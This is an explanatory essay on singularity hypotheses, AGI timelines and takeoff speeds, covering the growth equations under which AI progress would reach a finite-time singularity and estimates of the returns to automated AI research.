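# Singularity hypotheses and probabilistic forecasts of AI progress as guides for policy

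## What do "singularity", "timeline" and "takeoff" mean?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point in history beyond which technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI), changes too fast or too strangely for people to predict or control. A singularity hypothesis is the claim that such a point lies ahead. Probabilistic forecasters make a looser claim, assigning probabilities to a range of dates at which AI might reach a given level and a range of speeds at which it might improve from there. A third view is that no such point exists, and that AI changes the world only as fast as people and organisations adopt it. This matters to governments because laws, inspectorates and emergency plans take years to build, and the three views differ on what to build them for and how long there is.

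### Where the idea came from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, as 1/x does when x reaches zero. The mathematician John von Neumann seems to have applied the word to human affairs. The evidence is a 1958 tribute, reprinted in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009), in which Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about accelerating progress, which appeared to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the underlying idea back further, to the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904, Adams generalised from the doubling rate of coal extraction to a "Law of Acceleration". He later expected progress to resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest.

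The statistician I. J. Good introduced thinking machines to this discussion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The paper opens by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

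Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, popularized the modern use of "singularity" at a NASA symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers, computer networks, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought von Neumann had still been thinking of ordinary progress, whereas he considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. Without it, he thought, the world would get an excess of new technology that it never properly absorbed.

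The inventor Ray Kurzweil then popularized the idea. *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, describes the singularity as a future period, rather than an instant, in which technology changes so quickly and deeply that it irreversibly transforms human life, as people merge with their machines.

### Three claims under one word

These writers were not all describing the same thing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, grew tired of seeing their ideas mixed together. Yudkowsky (2007) separates three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much stronger one. The core claims support each other, but the stronger ones mostly conflict.

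Accelerating change is Kurzweil's school. Its core claim is that technological progress speeds up further progress, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so a careful observer can predict roughly when a given technology will arrive.

A smooth exponential has no special moment, although its graph always seems to have a bend. Take a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year. On a ten-year chart it reaches 1,024, and the line appears to turn upward around year 7. On a twenty-year chart it passes a million, year 7 looks flat, and the line appears to turn around year 17. The apparent bend moves because the scale of the chart has changed, while the quantity doubles every year throughout. Kevin Kelly made much the same complaint about Kurzweil's graphs on his site The Technium, writing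 that whenever anyone draws an exponential, it seems to shoot up to infinity "just about now". Kurzweil does claim something a little stronger than a plain exponential. He has the rate of progress itself doubling every decade, which would fit some 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate into the twenty-first century. But as he concedes, even that curve is finite at every date, and it would only look like a rupture to unenhanced humans.

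The event horizon is Vinge's version of the singularity, and it concerns what people can predict more than how fast AI progresses. Every forecast ever made has relied on people being the most intelligent minds on the planet. The strong version claims that nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do without being as smart, just as nobody could predict the chess computer Deep Blue's moves without playing at its level. This seems too strong, because a weak player who cannot guess Deep Blue's next move can still say with some confidence who will win, and a government may care more about the outcome than about each step.

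An intelligence explosion, the version of the singularity that Good and Yudkowsky favour, relies on feedback between intelligence and technology, in which each can produce more of the other. The mechanism is recursive self-improvement: AI systems help design better AI systems, which then contribute more. In Yudkowsky's strong form, modelled on a nuclear chain reaction, each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process continues until it meets physical limits. Many writers now use "intelligence explosion" more modestly, for any large AI-driven speed-up of AI progress in which advances that would have taken years take months or less. Whether the feedback keeps accelerating or dies out depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find, not on Kurzweil's curves. Muehlhauser (2012), writing with Anna Salamon, argued for taking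 an intelligence explosion seriously while expressly declining to assume that Moore's law (the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) would continue or that technological trends were exponential.

So someone who extends today's trend in computing to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both of the other schools, because Vinge holds that no one can forecast beyond that point and Good holds that progress after it would be much faster than the trend.

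Sandberg counted nine meanings, though he agreed that these three were the main groupings. Two of the others are especially confusing. One is the inflexion point, when progress is fastest and starts to slow down, which is close to the opposite of what most people mean. It fits the view of critics such as Modis, whose *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* argues that every natural process of exponential growth eventually proves to be an S-curve, steep in the middle and flat at the top. The other is literally infinite progress at a definite date. Sandberg found hardly anyone who believed in it, but he noted that people often dismiss the singularity as physically impossible because they assume it must mean this.

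The confusion over the term has continued since his paper. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (Axios, 2026) reports his remark alongside a similar one from Elon Musk. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) explained the singularity as the threshold at which AI surpasses humans, while *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (Zahn, 2026) explained it as the threshold at which AI can improve itself. These thresholds are different, because a system might help to design its successor while remaining worse than people at many other things. Axios added that the industry had not yet achieved full recursive self-improvement, since humans still chose the research goals. Altman's statement could therefore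 be roughly right or plainly wrong, depending on the definition used.

### Names for levels of AI

Forecasters mostly avoid the word and ask when AI will reach some stated level. The commonest level is artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly an AI system that matches people across most cognitive work. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a nonprofit that tests AI models, shows how far the definitions range:

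- A 1997 paper on international security required systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, and that could serve in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence.
- OpenAI's 2018 charter required highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.
- Google DeepMind researchers proposed a ladder of five levels in 2023, and placed ChatGPT on the lowest rung, as "emerging" AGI.
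- Some businesspeople prefer a financial test, such as $100 billion in profits or world economic growth of 10% a year.

METR defines AGI as AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that last for months. AGI had already arrived in 2023 by DeepMind's lowest level, but under the 10% growth test it could arrive many years after a system that met METR's definition. Two people who give different dates for AGI may therefore disagree only about what the term means.

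Superintelligence is a higher level of capability, at which AI greatly exceeds the best people in virtually all cognitive domains. The term "transformative AI" refers to AI's effects, not its test scores. Some writers require a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. The researcher Ajeya Cotra requires software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it everywhere it was profitable, a definition that the essay *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* treats as standard. Under this definition, software could qualify before most of the world had installed it.

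### Timelines and takeoff

In this field, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated level. A hypothetical timeline might give a 10% chance of AGI by 2028, 50% by 2035 and 80% by 2060, with the remaining 20% covering later dates and never. The date at 50% is the median. Newspapers tend to report only the median, which omits most of the forecast. Someone with this timeline should be only mildly surprised if AGI arrives in 2029 or in 2055.

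Takeoff is the path from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and its speed is the time this takes. A timeline says when the path might begin, and nothing about how long it is. AGI could come early and improve slowly, or come late and improve in a rush. (The word also has a looser use. Fortune (2025) explained takeoff as the moment at which AI begins to self-improve, which turns a duration into an event.)

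The usual scale for takeoff speed comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As Kokotajlo summarises it for the research group AI Impacts, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The length of a takeoff limits who can respond, because a legislature can act within a decade but not within an afternoon. Usage varies here too, since Cotton-Barratt and Ord count a takeoff of several months as fast, while Bostrom would call it moderate.

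Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a definition of slow takeoff that can be checked against economic statistics. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Even a slow takeoff would be fast by current standards, since doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% in recent decades. But the world would go through a period of very rapid change before the period of extreme change, and so would get some warning. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) thought a slow takeoff more likely because it is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. Somebody would therefore build a slightly worse AGI first, and that would already transform the world.

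A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would be very unusual, but not entirely unprecedented. Kokotajlo searched estimates of gross world product for doublings that did not follow an earlier doubling at most four times as long, and found only two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years, and something similar probably happened between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The figures for those periods are sparse guesses.

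### Why a fast takeoff can go with slow diffusion

Bostrom measures takeoff by what AI can do, while Christiano measures it by what the economy produces. The two measures can differ because diffusion, the spread of an existing capability through firms, governments and daily life, can be slow even when capability is advancing fast.

Suppose a company sets its best AI system to work on AI research. The result is a better system, which the company can use at once by copying it onto machines it already owns. Several rounds of this might pass within a year without any outside customer having to agree to anything. Meanwhile, a hospital that wants to use the new system needs approval from a regulator, a bank has to rewrite its procedures, and a manufacturer has to build a factory. Takeoff may be nearly over inside the company while national economic statistics show very little change. Cotton-Barratt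 and Ord in effect allow for this difference, because they say takeoff ends either when AI far exceeds people in almost all areas or when AI does almost all the economically productive work, and these two points could be years apart.

The measures can also conflict in the other direction, because a takeoff can be fast by Christiano's test even if the AI part of the economy grows at a steady rate, with no breakthrough. The essay *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the AI part starts at one thousandth of world output and quadruples every year, while the rest grows at 3%. After four years, total output is up by only 38%. About half a year later the first one-year doubling begins, and no four-year doubling has come before it, so the takeoff counts as fast.

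Economic output is therefore a poor warning of dangerous AI, though it is already measured and may be useful for settling bets. A system that could design a weapon or break into a power grid would be dangerous as soon as it existed, but its effect would appear in growth figures only after many people had found uses for it.

### Three ways to plan

From these ideas come three framings, by which is meant three habits of planning.

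In the decisive-point framing, people plan around one event, such as the arrival of AGI or the start of an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists some of the issues that would quickly follow such an event, including new weapons, the possibility that whoever controls superintelligence seizes power, and the legal standing of digital beings. It urges early preparation because the pace afterwards would leave little time to deliberate.

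Under the probabilistic framing, policymakers plan around distributions over dates and speeds, and can assign a probability to an explosion. Under the gradualist framing, they assume that no single event matters and that effects arrive through diffusion. The cognitive scientist Marcus gives one reason for this view in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He doubts there will ever be "a single magic moment" because intelligence has many dimensions and AI has advanced much further on some than on others.

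| Framing | Shape of progress | Event that matters | Question for a policymaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive point | A break, after which change outruns human institutions | AGI, or the start of an intelligence explosion | What must be in place before it happens? |
| Probabilistic | Uncertain: many dates and many speeds, each with some probability | Several possible events, none of them certain | What is worth doing across the whole range, and what evidence should change the plan? |
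| Gradualist | Continuous and uneven, at the speed of adoption | None | Where are people using AI now, and with what results? |

Fisher and Severini similarly distinguish "strong transformationalists", who think a radical transformation is inevitable, from "weak" ones, who think it is likely, and skeptics, who think it is neither. They group people by how much they expect AI to change society, while the table groups them by how they expect the change to unfold. The two groupings need not match. For example, a gradualist may expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, over about as many decades.

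## Under what conditions does growth reach a single point?

Sandberg found hardly anyone who expected infinite progress on a definite date, but the idea has a source in mathematics. Some simple growth equations have solutions that go to infinity on a date that can be calculated from the starting conditions. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, and several people who model AI research have found that their equations can produce one. Fast growth is not enough to produce a singularity, and neither is accelerating growth. One of the other requirements concerns how long each round of improvement takes, which the usual equations leave out.

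### From steady doubling to a singularity

Let A be the capability of AI systems on some numerical scale. If better AI speeds up the work of improving AI, the simplest equation for its growth is

dA/dt = kA^p

Here dA/dt is the rate at which A rises, k is a positive constant, and the exponent p sets how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth.

When p is exactly 1, doubling A doubles the rate of improvement. A then grows exponentially, and every doubling takes equally long. When p is between 0 and 1, growth is slower than exponential. (If p is ½, for instance, A eventually grows as the square of time.)

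When p is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the rate of improvement, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, retells an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave in 1985. Suppose AI researchers take over the job of making computers faster, and their first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The researchers run on those computers, so they now work twice as fast, and the next doubling takes one year. Each later doubling also takes half as long as the one before, which corresponds to p = 2. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

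To find the date for any p above 1, divide both sides of the equation by A^p and integrate. With A₀ as the starting level and t as the time elapsed, this gives

1/A^(p−1) = 1/A₀^(p−1) − (p−1)kt

The right-hand side falls in a straight line, so it must reach zero at some point, and when it does A is infinite. If g is the growth rate at the start, the date is

T = 1/((p−1)g)

and on the way there A = A₀/(1 − t/T)^(1/(p−1)). The singularity comes sooner if growth is already fast, or if p is well above 1. As p falls towards 1, the date recedes without limit.

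### Where the exponent comes from

Modellers derive p from a theory of how research works. Semi-endogenous growth theory, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, explains technological progress by the number of researchers and the difficulty of finding new ideas. Its central equation, applied to AI software, is

dA/dt = cA^(1−β)E^λ

where A is now the quality of the software, E is the amount of research labour and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures what extra researchers contribute. In Jones's theory it is at most 1, because people working at the same time partly duplicate one another's efforts. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already made: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance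 between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Nobody can make either discovery twice.

With a fixed number of human researchers, p is 1 − β. That is below 1 whenever β is positive, so the percentage growth rate falls over time. In Jones's theory, growth stays exponential only because the number of researchers keeps rising. If research labour grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. This ratio is the returns to research effort, r, so each doubling of research labour eventually produces r doublings of A. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort.

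AI changes the arithmetic because it can supply the labour. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider a company that has fully automated its AI research and has a fixed stock of computers. If A measures how efficiently its systems run, then doubling A allows the same computers to run twice as many automated researchers. E is therefore proportional to A, and substituting this into the research equation gives

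dA/dt = (constant) × A^(1−β) × A^λ = (constant) × A^(1+λ−β)

So p = 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when r is above 1. A doubling of labour then produces more than one doubling of software quality, which supplies more than one further doubling of labour.

Ord uses r for the exponent p, while Chan and colleagues use it for the ratio λ/β. The two quantities cross 1 together but otherwise differ, since p − 1 = β(r − 1), where r is the ratio. The ratio determines whether the equation has a singularity, but the date of the singularity also depends on β.

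The claim that E is proportional to A is the step most open to challenge. Chan and colleagues themselves call it potentially questionable when A measures better systems instead of cheaper ones. If research labour rose only as the square root of A, then with their values of λ and β, which the worked example below uses, p would drop from 1.39 to 0.69 and growth would slow down after full automation.

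Tadepalli's deeper objection is to equations that treat research labour as a single quantity. Such equations imply that enough mediocre researchers can replace any brilliant one, so some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and I think most people who have worked in research do too.

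 Tadepalli's own model splits AI progress in two. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it gets from each unit of computing on those tasks. As A rises, the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ), and efficiency grows in proportion to A^η. A third number, σ, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how easily progress on one task makes up for a lack of it on another. The model has a singularity only if two inequalities both hold:

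- λη > β, so that the supply of automated labour outgrows the rising difficulty of ideas.
- λμ > (1−σ)β, so that the tasks still waiting for humans shrink fast enough.

If only efficiency improves, the automated workforce keeps growing but is eventually held up by the few humans who do the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same computers over more and more tasks. The condition is therefore stricter than r > 1 because it has two requirements, but looser because a singularity can happen in this model even though AI never automates all of the research.

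None of these models sets the threshold at a particular level of AI. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes development as self-amplifying once gains in research ability reproduce from one development cycle to the next faster than research gets harder. A system could match people at all cognitive work and still not meet this condition. Cunningham and colleagues point out that Good's intelligence explosion therefore need not follow if returns diminish quickly enough.

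### A worked example

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from Chan and colleagues. This makes p equal to 1.39. The ratio r is also about 1.39, but only because β happens to be close to 1. For the starting growth rate they use 0.154 a month, at which A would double in 4.5 months if the rate stayed the same. The singularity then comes at

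T = 1/(0.39 × 0.154) = 16.65 months

The table compares this curve with an exponential that starts at the same rate.

| Time elapsed | A when p = 1.39 | A when p = 1 | Growth rate when p = 1.39, against the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8.3 months (half of T) | 5.9 | 3.6 | 2 times |
| 15.0 months (nine tenths of T) | about 370 | 10 | 10 times |
| 16.5 months (99% of T) | about 134,000 | 12.7 | 100 times |
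| 16.65 months (T) | infinite | 13 | infinite |

For the first eight months the two curves are not very far apart, and most of the difference comes in the last few weeks.

These figures illustrate the equation and are not forecasts, as Li and colleagues say of their own numbers. They assume full automation at month zero, no shortage of computing or data, and constant λ and β. Small changes to the inputs also move the date considerably. If 4.5 months is the actual length of the first doubling, rather than the time it would take at the initial rate, T becomes 19 months. Chan and colleagues use the 4.5 months in this way. In their calculation, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, and progress is ten times faster after about 17 months.

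The value of λ is also rather odd. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of progress, which Jones's theory rules out. If λ is 1 instead and r stays the same, β has to be 0.72, and the singularity moves to about 23 months. If β is 1.01 and r is also 1.01, just above the threshold, it moves to about 54 years. Halfway through those 54 years, A would have doubled 99 times, so some physical limit would surely have intervened. Existing estimates of r are too uncertain to show whether it is above or below 1. These calculations also assume that progress is perfectly smooth, but Li and colleagues show that if ideas arrive at random, the single date becomes a spread of dates.

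### Faster than exponential, with no singularity

The equation dA/dt = kA^p is convenient, but real growth need not follow it. Ord considers the more general equation dA/dt = f(A), where f is any function that stays positive.

The time A takes to rise by a small amount is that amount divided by the speed, or dA/f(A). Adding up these times over the whole climb gives

T = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

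A reaches infinity on a definite date if the total is finite; otherwise A never reaches it, however fast A grows. Ord calls the requirement of a finite total the blow-up condition.

When f is a power of A, any growth faster than exponential also meets this condition. This is not true of every f. If dA/dt = A log A, the growth rate is log A, which keeps rising, so A overtakes every exponential. But log A itself only grows exponentially, so A is finite on every date. For example, if log A doubles every year and A starts at 10, then A is 100 after one year, 10,000 after two, 100 million after three, and 10 quadrillion after four.

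| Rate of growth, f(A) | How A grows | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|
| √A | As the square of time | No |
| A | Exponentially | No |
| A log A | As an exponential of an exponential | No |
| A(log A)² | Faster than any power law allows | Yes |
| A^1.001 | Almost exponentially for a very long time | Yes |
| A² | In proportion to 1/(T − t) | Yes |

Growth like A log A could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rises slowly, in proportion to log A. Kurzweil thought this form more plausible than a power above 1 because it doesn't reach infinity in finite time. Still, only a narrow band of functions lies between A and those that do, and Ord concedes that growth could leave this band if ideas were slightly harder to find or researchers duplicated slightly more work.

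The blow-up condition depends on f at every level of A, including levels that no one has yet reached, so measuring p today is not enough to predict a singularity. Suppose some measure of AI grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If this pattern continued, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), which is finite at all times, so a rising growth rate does not by itself imply a singularity.

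There are also specific reasons to expect the feedback to weaken. Cunningham and colleagues think AI will probably help with some parts of model training much more than others, causing temporary "growth spurts". If a piece of code already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its speed. Or suppose training needs two processes and AI improves only one. Once that process costs almost nothing, the other accounts for nearly all the remaining cost, so improving the first further hardly matters. The spurt then ends unless AI starts to help with the other process too.

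### Why the length of each round matters

In all these equations, an increase in A speeds up research immediately. In practice, developers have to design, train and deploy a better system before it can help them with the next one. Ord calls this delay the generation time, by analogy with population growth and nuclear chain reactions.

A continuous equation describes feedback well enough when the delay between steps is very short. If a microphone stands 30 metres from its own speaker, for example, the feedback gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to reach the microphone. The steps in AI development are much longer, and a training run alone can take three months or more.

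Suppose every round takes three months. Only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount to A, so A is finite on that date no matter how large the improvements are. If each round adds A² to A, which would cause a singularity in the continuous equation, A grows as an exponential of an exponential.

For a singularity, infinitely many rounds must fit in before the date, so the generation time must shrink towards zero quickly enough. If the rounds last 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on, they all fit into a year. If they last 6 months, 3 months, 2 months, 1.5 months and so on (6 divided by the number of the round), they also shrink towards zero, but too slowly. Ten rounds take about 18 months, a hundred take 31 and a thousand take 45, and the total has no upper limit.

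Ord proves that a singularity occurs in this setting if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total, which he calls the Zeno condition, and the gains in A add up to infinity. Easily meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. A system that multiplies its capability by an enormous factor in every round has no singularity if the nth round takes 1/n of a year. A system that adds only 1/n in the nth round does have one if that round takes 1/n^1.01 of a year. Accelerating growth without a singularity, which seemed like an oddity in the continuous equations, becomes the normal case.

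The doubling time of A is no substitute for the generation time. If each round still takes three months but brings a larger gain than the last, the doubling time falls towards zero without a singularity. Ord therefore suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times.

Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by another route. They keep the continuous research equation but let today's research labour depend on the AI of some fixed time ago, D, to allow for deployment. Ideas still get harder according to today's A. If B stands for A^β, the equation simplifies to

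dB/dt = (constant) × B(t − D)^r

Over any stretch of length D, the right-hand side depends only on values of B from the stretch before. Those values are finite, so B stays finite over this stretch and, by the same argument, over every later one. Any fixed delay, even a single day, therefore removes the singularity for every value of r. The same is true of the version with randomly timed ideas.

With a delay, growth is still faster than exponential if r is above 1. For a delay of three months and the values from the worked example, log A, and so the number of digits in A, eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. But the delay greatly slows early growth. If A is flat for the three months before the start, a numerical solution gives only about ten times its initial level after 16.65 months, when A becomes infinite in the equation without a delay.

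Some feedback is much faster than a training run. An AI agent can rewrite its surrounding software in seconds, and Li and colleagues note that their proof does not cover a system with an additional, instantaneous channel. Ord replies that the fast loops improve only a small part of what makes AI good at research. An agent that keeps redesigning its own tools will probably run out of useful changes if the underlying model stays the same. Better training methods take months, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. This is a judgement about engineering, not a theorem, but I think anyone who predicts a true singularity should have to explain how every necessary step could become arbitrarily short.

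### Where the equations stop working

Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes A will really become infinite. Physicists often treat a singularity in a model as a sign that the model fails before that point and that something it omits must then dominate. AI modellers treat singularities in their own models the same way. Chan and colleagues write that their equations break down in the limit because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited. They add that r must eventually fall below 1 as progress approaches physical limits.

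The equations can still be useful. Exponential growth describes bacteria in a dish well until they run short of food. An equation with p above 1 could likewise describe AI well for a while, and A rises so steeply that capability could increase enormously even if that period is short.

Ord sketches what a more realistic path might look like:

1. Human researchers drive progress, and A grows exponentially at today's sort of pace.
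2. AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls. The growth rate climbs, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The generation time reaches a floor. Growth is exponential again, but at machine speed.
4. A approaches a ceiling and levels off.

The ceiling could be far below the limits of intelligence. It might come from silicon chips, the type of algorithm, or a lack of training data about things people rarely write down.

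A measure of AI can also reach infinity without anything very dramatic happening. If a system becomes perfectly reliable at some set of tasks, the average time it works before making a mistake becomes infinite, but its score on those tasks only reaches 100%, and it might still be poor at everything else. Ord has the same worry about METR's time horizon, a popular measure based on how long a task AI can complete, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kind of tasks METR tests, not infinite intelligence.

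The date T is the least important part of the calculation for a policymaker. In the worked example, A reaches 10 times its starting level after 9.9 months, 100 times after 13.9, 1,000 times after 15.5 and a million times after 16.6. AI could do far more in the end if the ceiling were a million times the starting level rather than 100 times, but the fast growth would last less than three months longer. A government that waited for an unmistakable moment near the end would lose almost all the time it had to act.

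Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth that reaches infinity in finite time, while Chan and colleagues use the term more loosely, without requiring infinity. Fast growth can still be dangerous without a singularity. Ord points out that if automation made AI research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring as much progress as a decade at the human pace. If a regulator took two years to set up, AI would advance in that time by as much as it would in twenty years at the human pace.

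## Is AI research speeding itself up enough to cause an intelligence explosion?

The growth equations give the conditions AI research must meet for progress to keep accelerating, but they can't show that it meets them. The philosopher Thorstad (2024) makes the fullest argument that it doesn't in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, drawing mainly on the history of other technologies. AI companies have since handed much of their own research to AI systems, so his objections can now be compared with some direct measurements, though these are patchy and come mostly from one company.

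### The claim Thorstad rejects

Thorstad disputes the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until they are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, and disputes only the growth after that. He argues that such growth would be extraordinary, so the claim has a low prior probability and needs strong evidence. A period of fast growth is not enough evidence, because growth can slow. For example, world population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous 1960 model of the trend projected an infinite population in 2026, but demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

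This seems right about the claim Thorstad attacks, but many people who worry about an intelligence explosion now claim much less. If AI research ran ten times faster for eighteen months and then stalled, it would produce as much progress as fifteen years at the old pace. That would meet Chan and colleagues' looser definition of an explosion, even if the resulting systems surpassed humans by far less than humans surpass mice. Thorstad explicitly sets aside weaker economic versions of the hypothesis, which he considers contentious but worth taking seriously. His other objections therefore need testing against the more modest claim too.

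### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, because the easiest discoveries are made first and later ones take more work. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research spending (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced fewer than one. Similarly, keeping Moore's law going for computer chips took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. He argues that automated researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems themselves, whoever works on them.

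Modellers of an intelligence explosion accept all of this and include it in their equations as β. In their models, an explosion depends on whether r, the returns to research effort, is above 1.

Thorstad's own example of computer chips easily passes this test. Output doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, or about 21 times, while effort rose eighteenfold, or about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore came with roughly five doublings of output, which puts r at about 5. This doesn't mean that chip design was about to explode, because the effort figure includes capital as well as labour, and Chan and colleagues note that r is lower when only labour can grow. Factories also take years to build. Still, research productivity can fall a long way while r remains well above 1.

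For AI software, the most cited estimates come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They compared past progress in three subfields of AI with growth in research labour, which they approximated by the number of people who had published papers in each subfield. Their central values of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% credible intervals, as Chan and colleagues report them, are 1.07 to 3.21, 0.73 to 2.09, and 0.38 to 2.71, so r could easily be below 1 in two of the three subfields.

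Tadepalli compares two of these values with his own estimate and with estimates by Davidson and Houlden (2025), Erdil and colleagues (2024), and Eth and Davidson (2025).

| Estimate | Area | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
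| Tadepalli | Efficiency of AI systems on fixed tasks | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas | None given | 1–4 |

All of these figures could be too high. Computing power grew quickly over the same years, and some algorithms, such as the transformer design behind current language models, help much more at large scale. Some of the gains attributed to researchers may have depended on bigger computers. The figures could also be too low, because most of them leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as giving it better tools. And economists have checked equations of this kind only against growth of a few percent a year, while an explosion would involve far faster growth.

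Using Ho and Whitfill's central values, Chan and colleagues expect progress to be ten times faster about 17 months after full automation, if nothing else gets in the way. But r alone does not determine how dramatic full automation would be, because the workforce might jump in size at the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that one developer could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, provided expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's systems. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) that OpenAI can generate in a day by the number a model needs for a day's research. Leading companies currently employ thousands of researchers. On the pessimistic assumption that each tenfold increase in researchers only doubles the pace of progress, a thousandfold increase would still make progress eight times faster at first.

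If r is below 1, the pace would then fall, but perhaps slowly. For example, if r is 0.73, the bottom of the range for computer vision, and β is 1, software would improve about thirteenfold before the pace halved. A government could therefore face a very large burst of progress even if the feedback were too weak to sustain itself.

### Bottlenecks

Thorstad also expects the slowest parts of the work to hold back the rest. He notes that if one tenth of an algorithm stays as slow as before, the whole runs at most ten times faster, however much the other nine tenths speed up. He thinks one such obstacle would be enough to slow self-improvement.

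A tenfold ceiling would rule out the explosion that Thorstad describes, but not the one that Chan and colleagues describe. The ceiling would also rise if AI kept learning to do the tasks that are hard to automate. If these shrank from a tenth of the work to a hundredth, the limit would rise from 10 times to 100 times. Davidson and colleagues (2026) found in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks resist automation. But Chan and colleagues, who cite this result, say that nobody has good data on which tasks those will be.

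Tadepalli tries to fill this gap with METR's time horizon, here the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. He fitted a curve to the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks and found that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that humans still have to do. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to more computing power. On these figures, AI is learning new research tasks more than three times as fast as an explosion requires.

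The result is less clear for the efficiency of AI systems on tasks they can already do. Tadepalli estimates that this efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading companies grow about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the two growth rates is the 1.07 in the table. He then drew all his inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both conditions for an explosion held in 49% of draws. In another 37%, AI learned new tasks quickly enough but efficiency grew too slowly.

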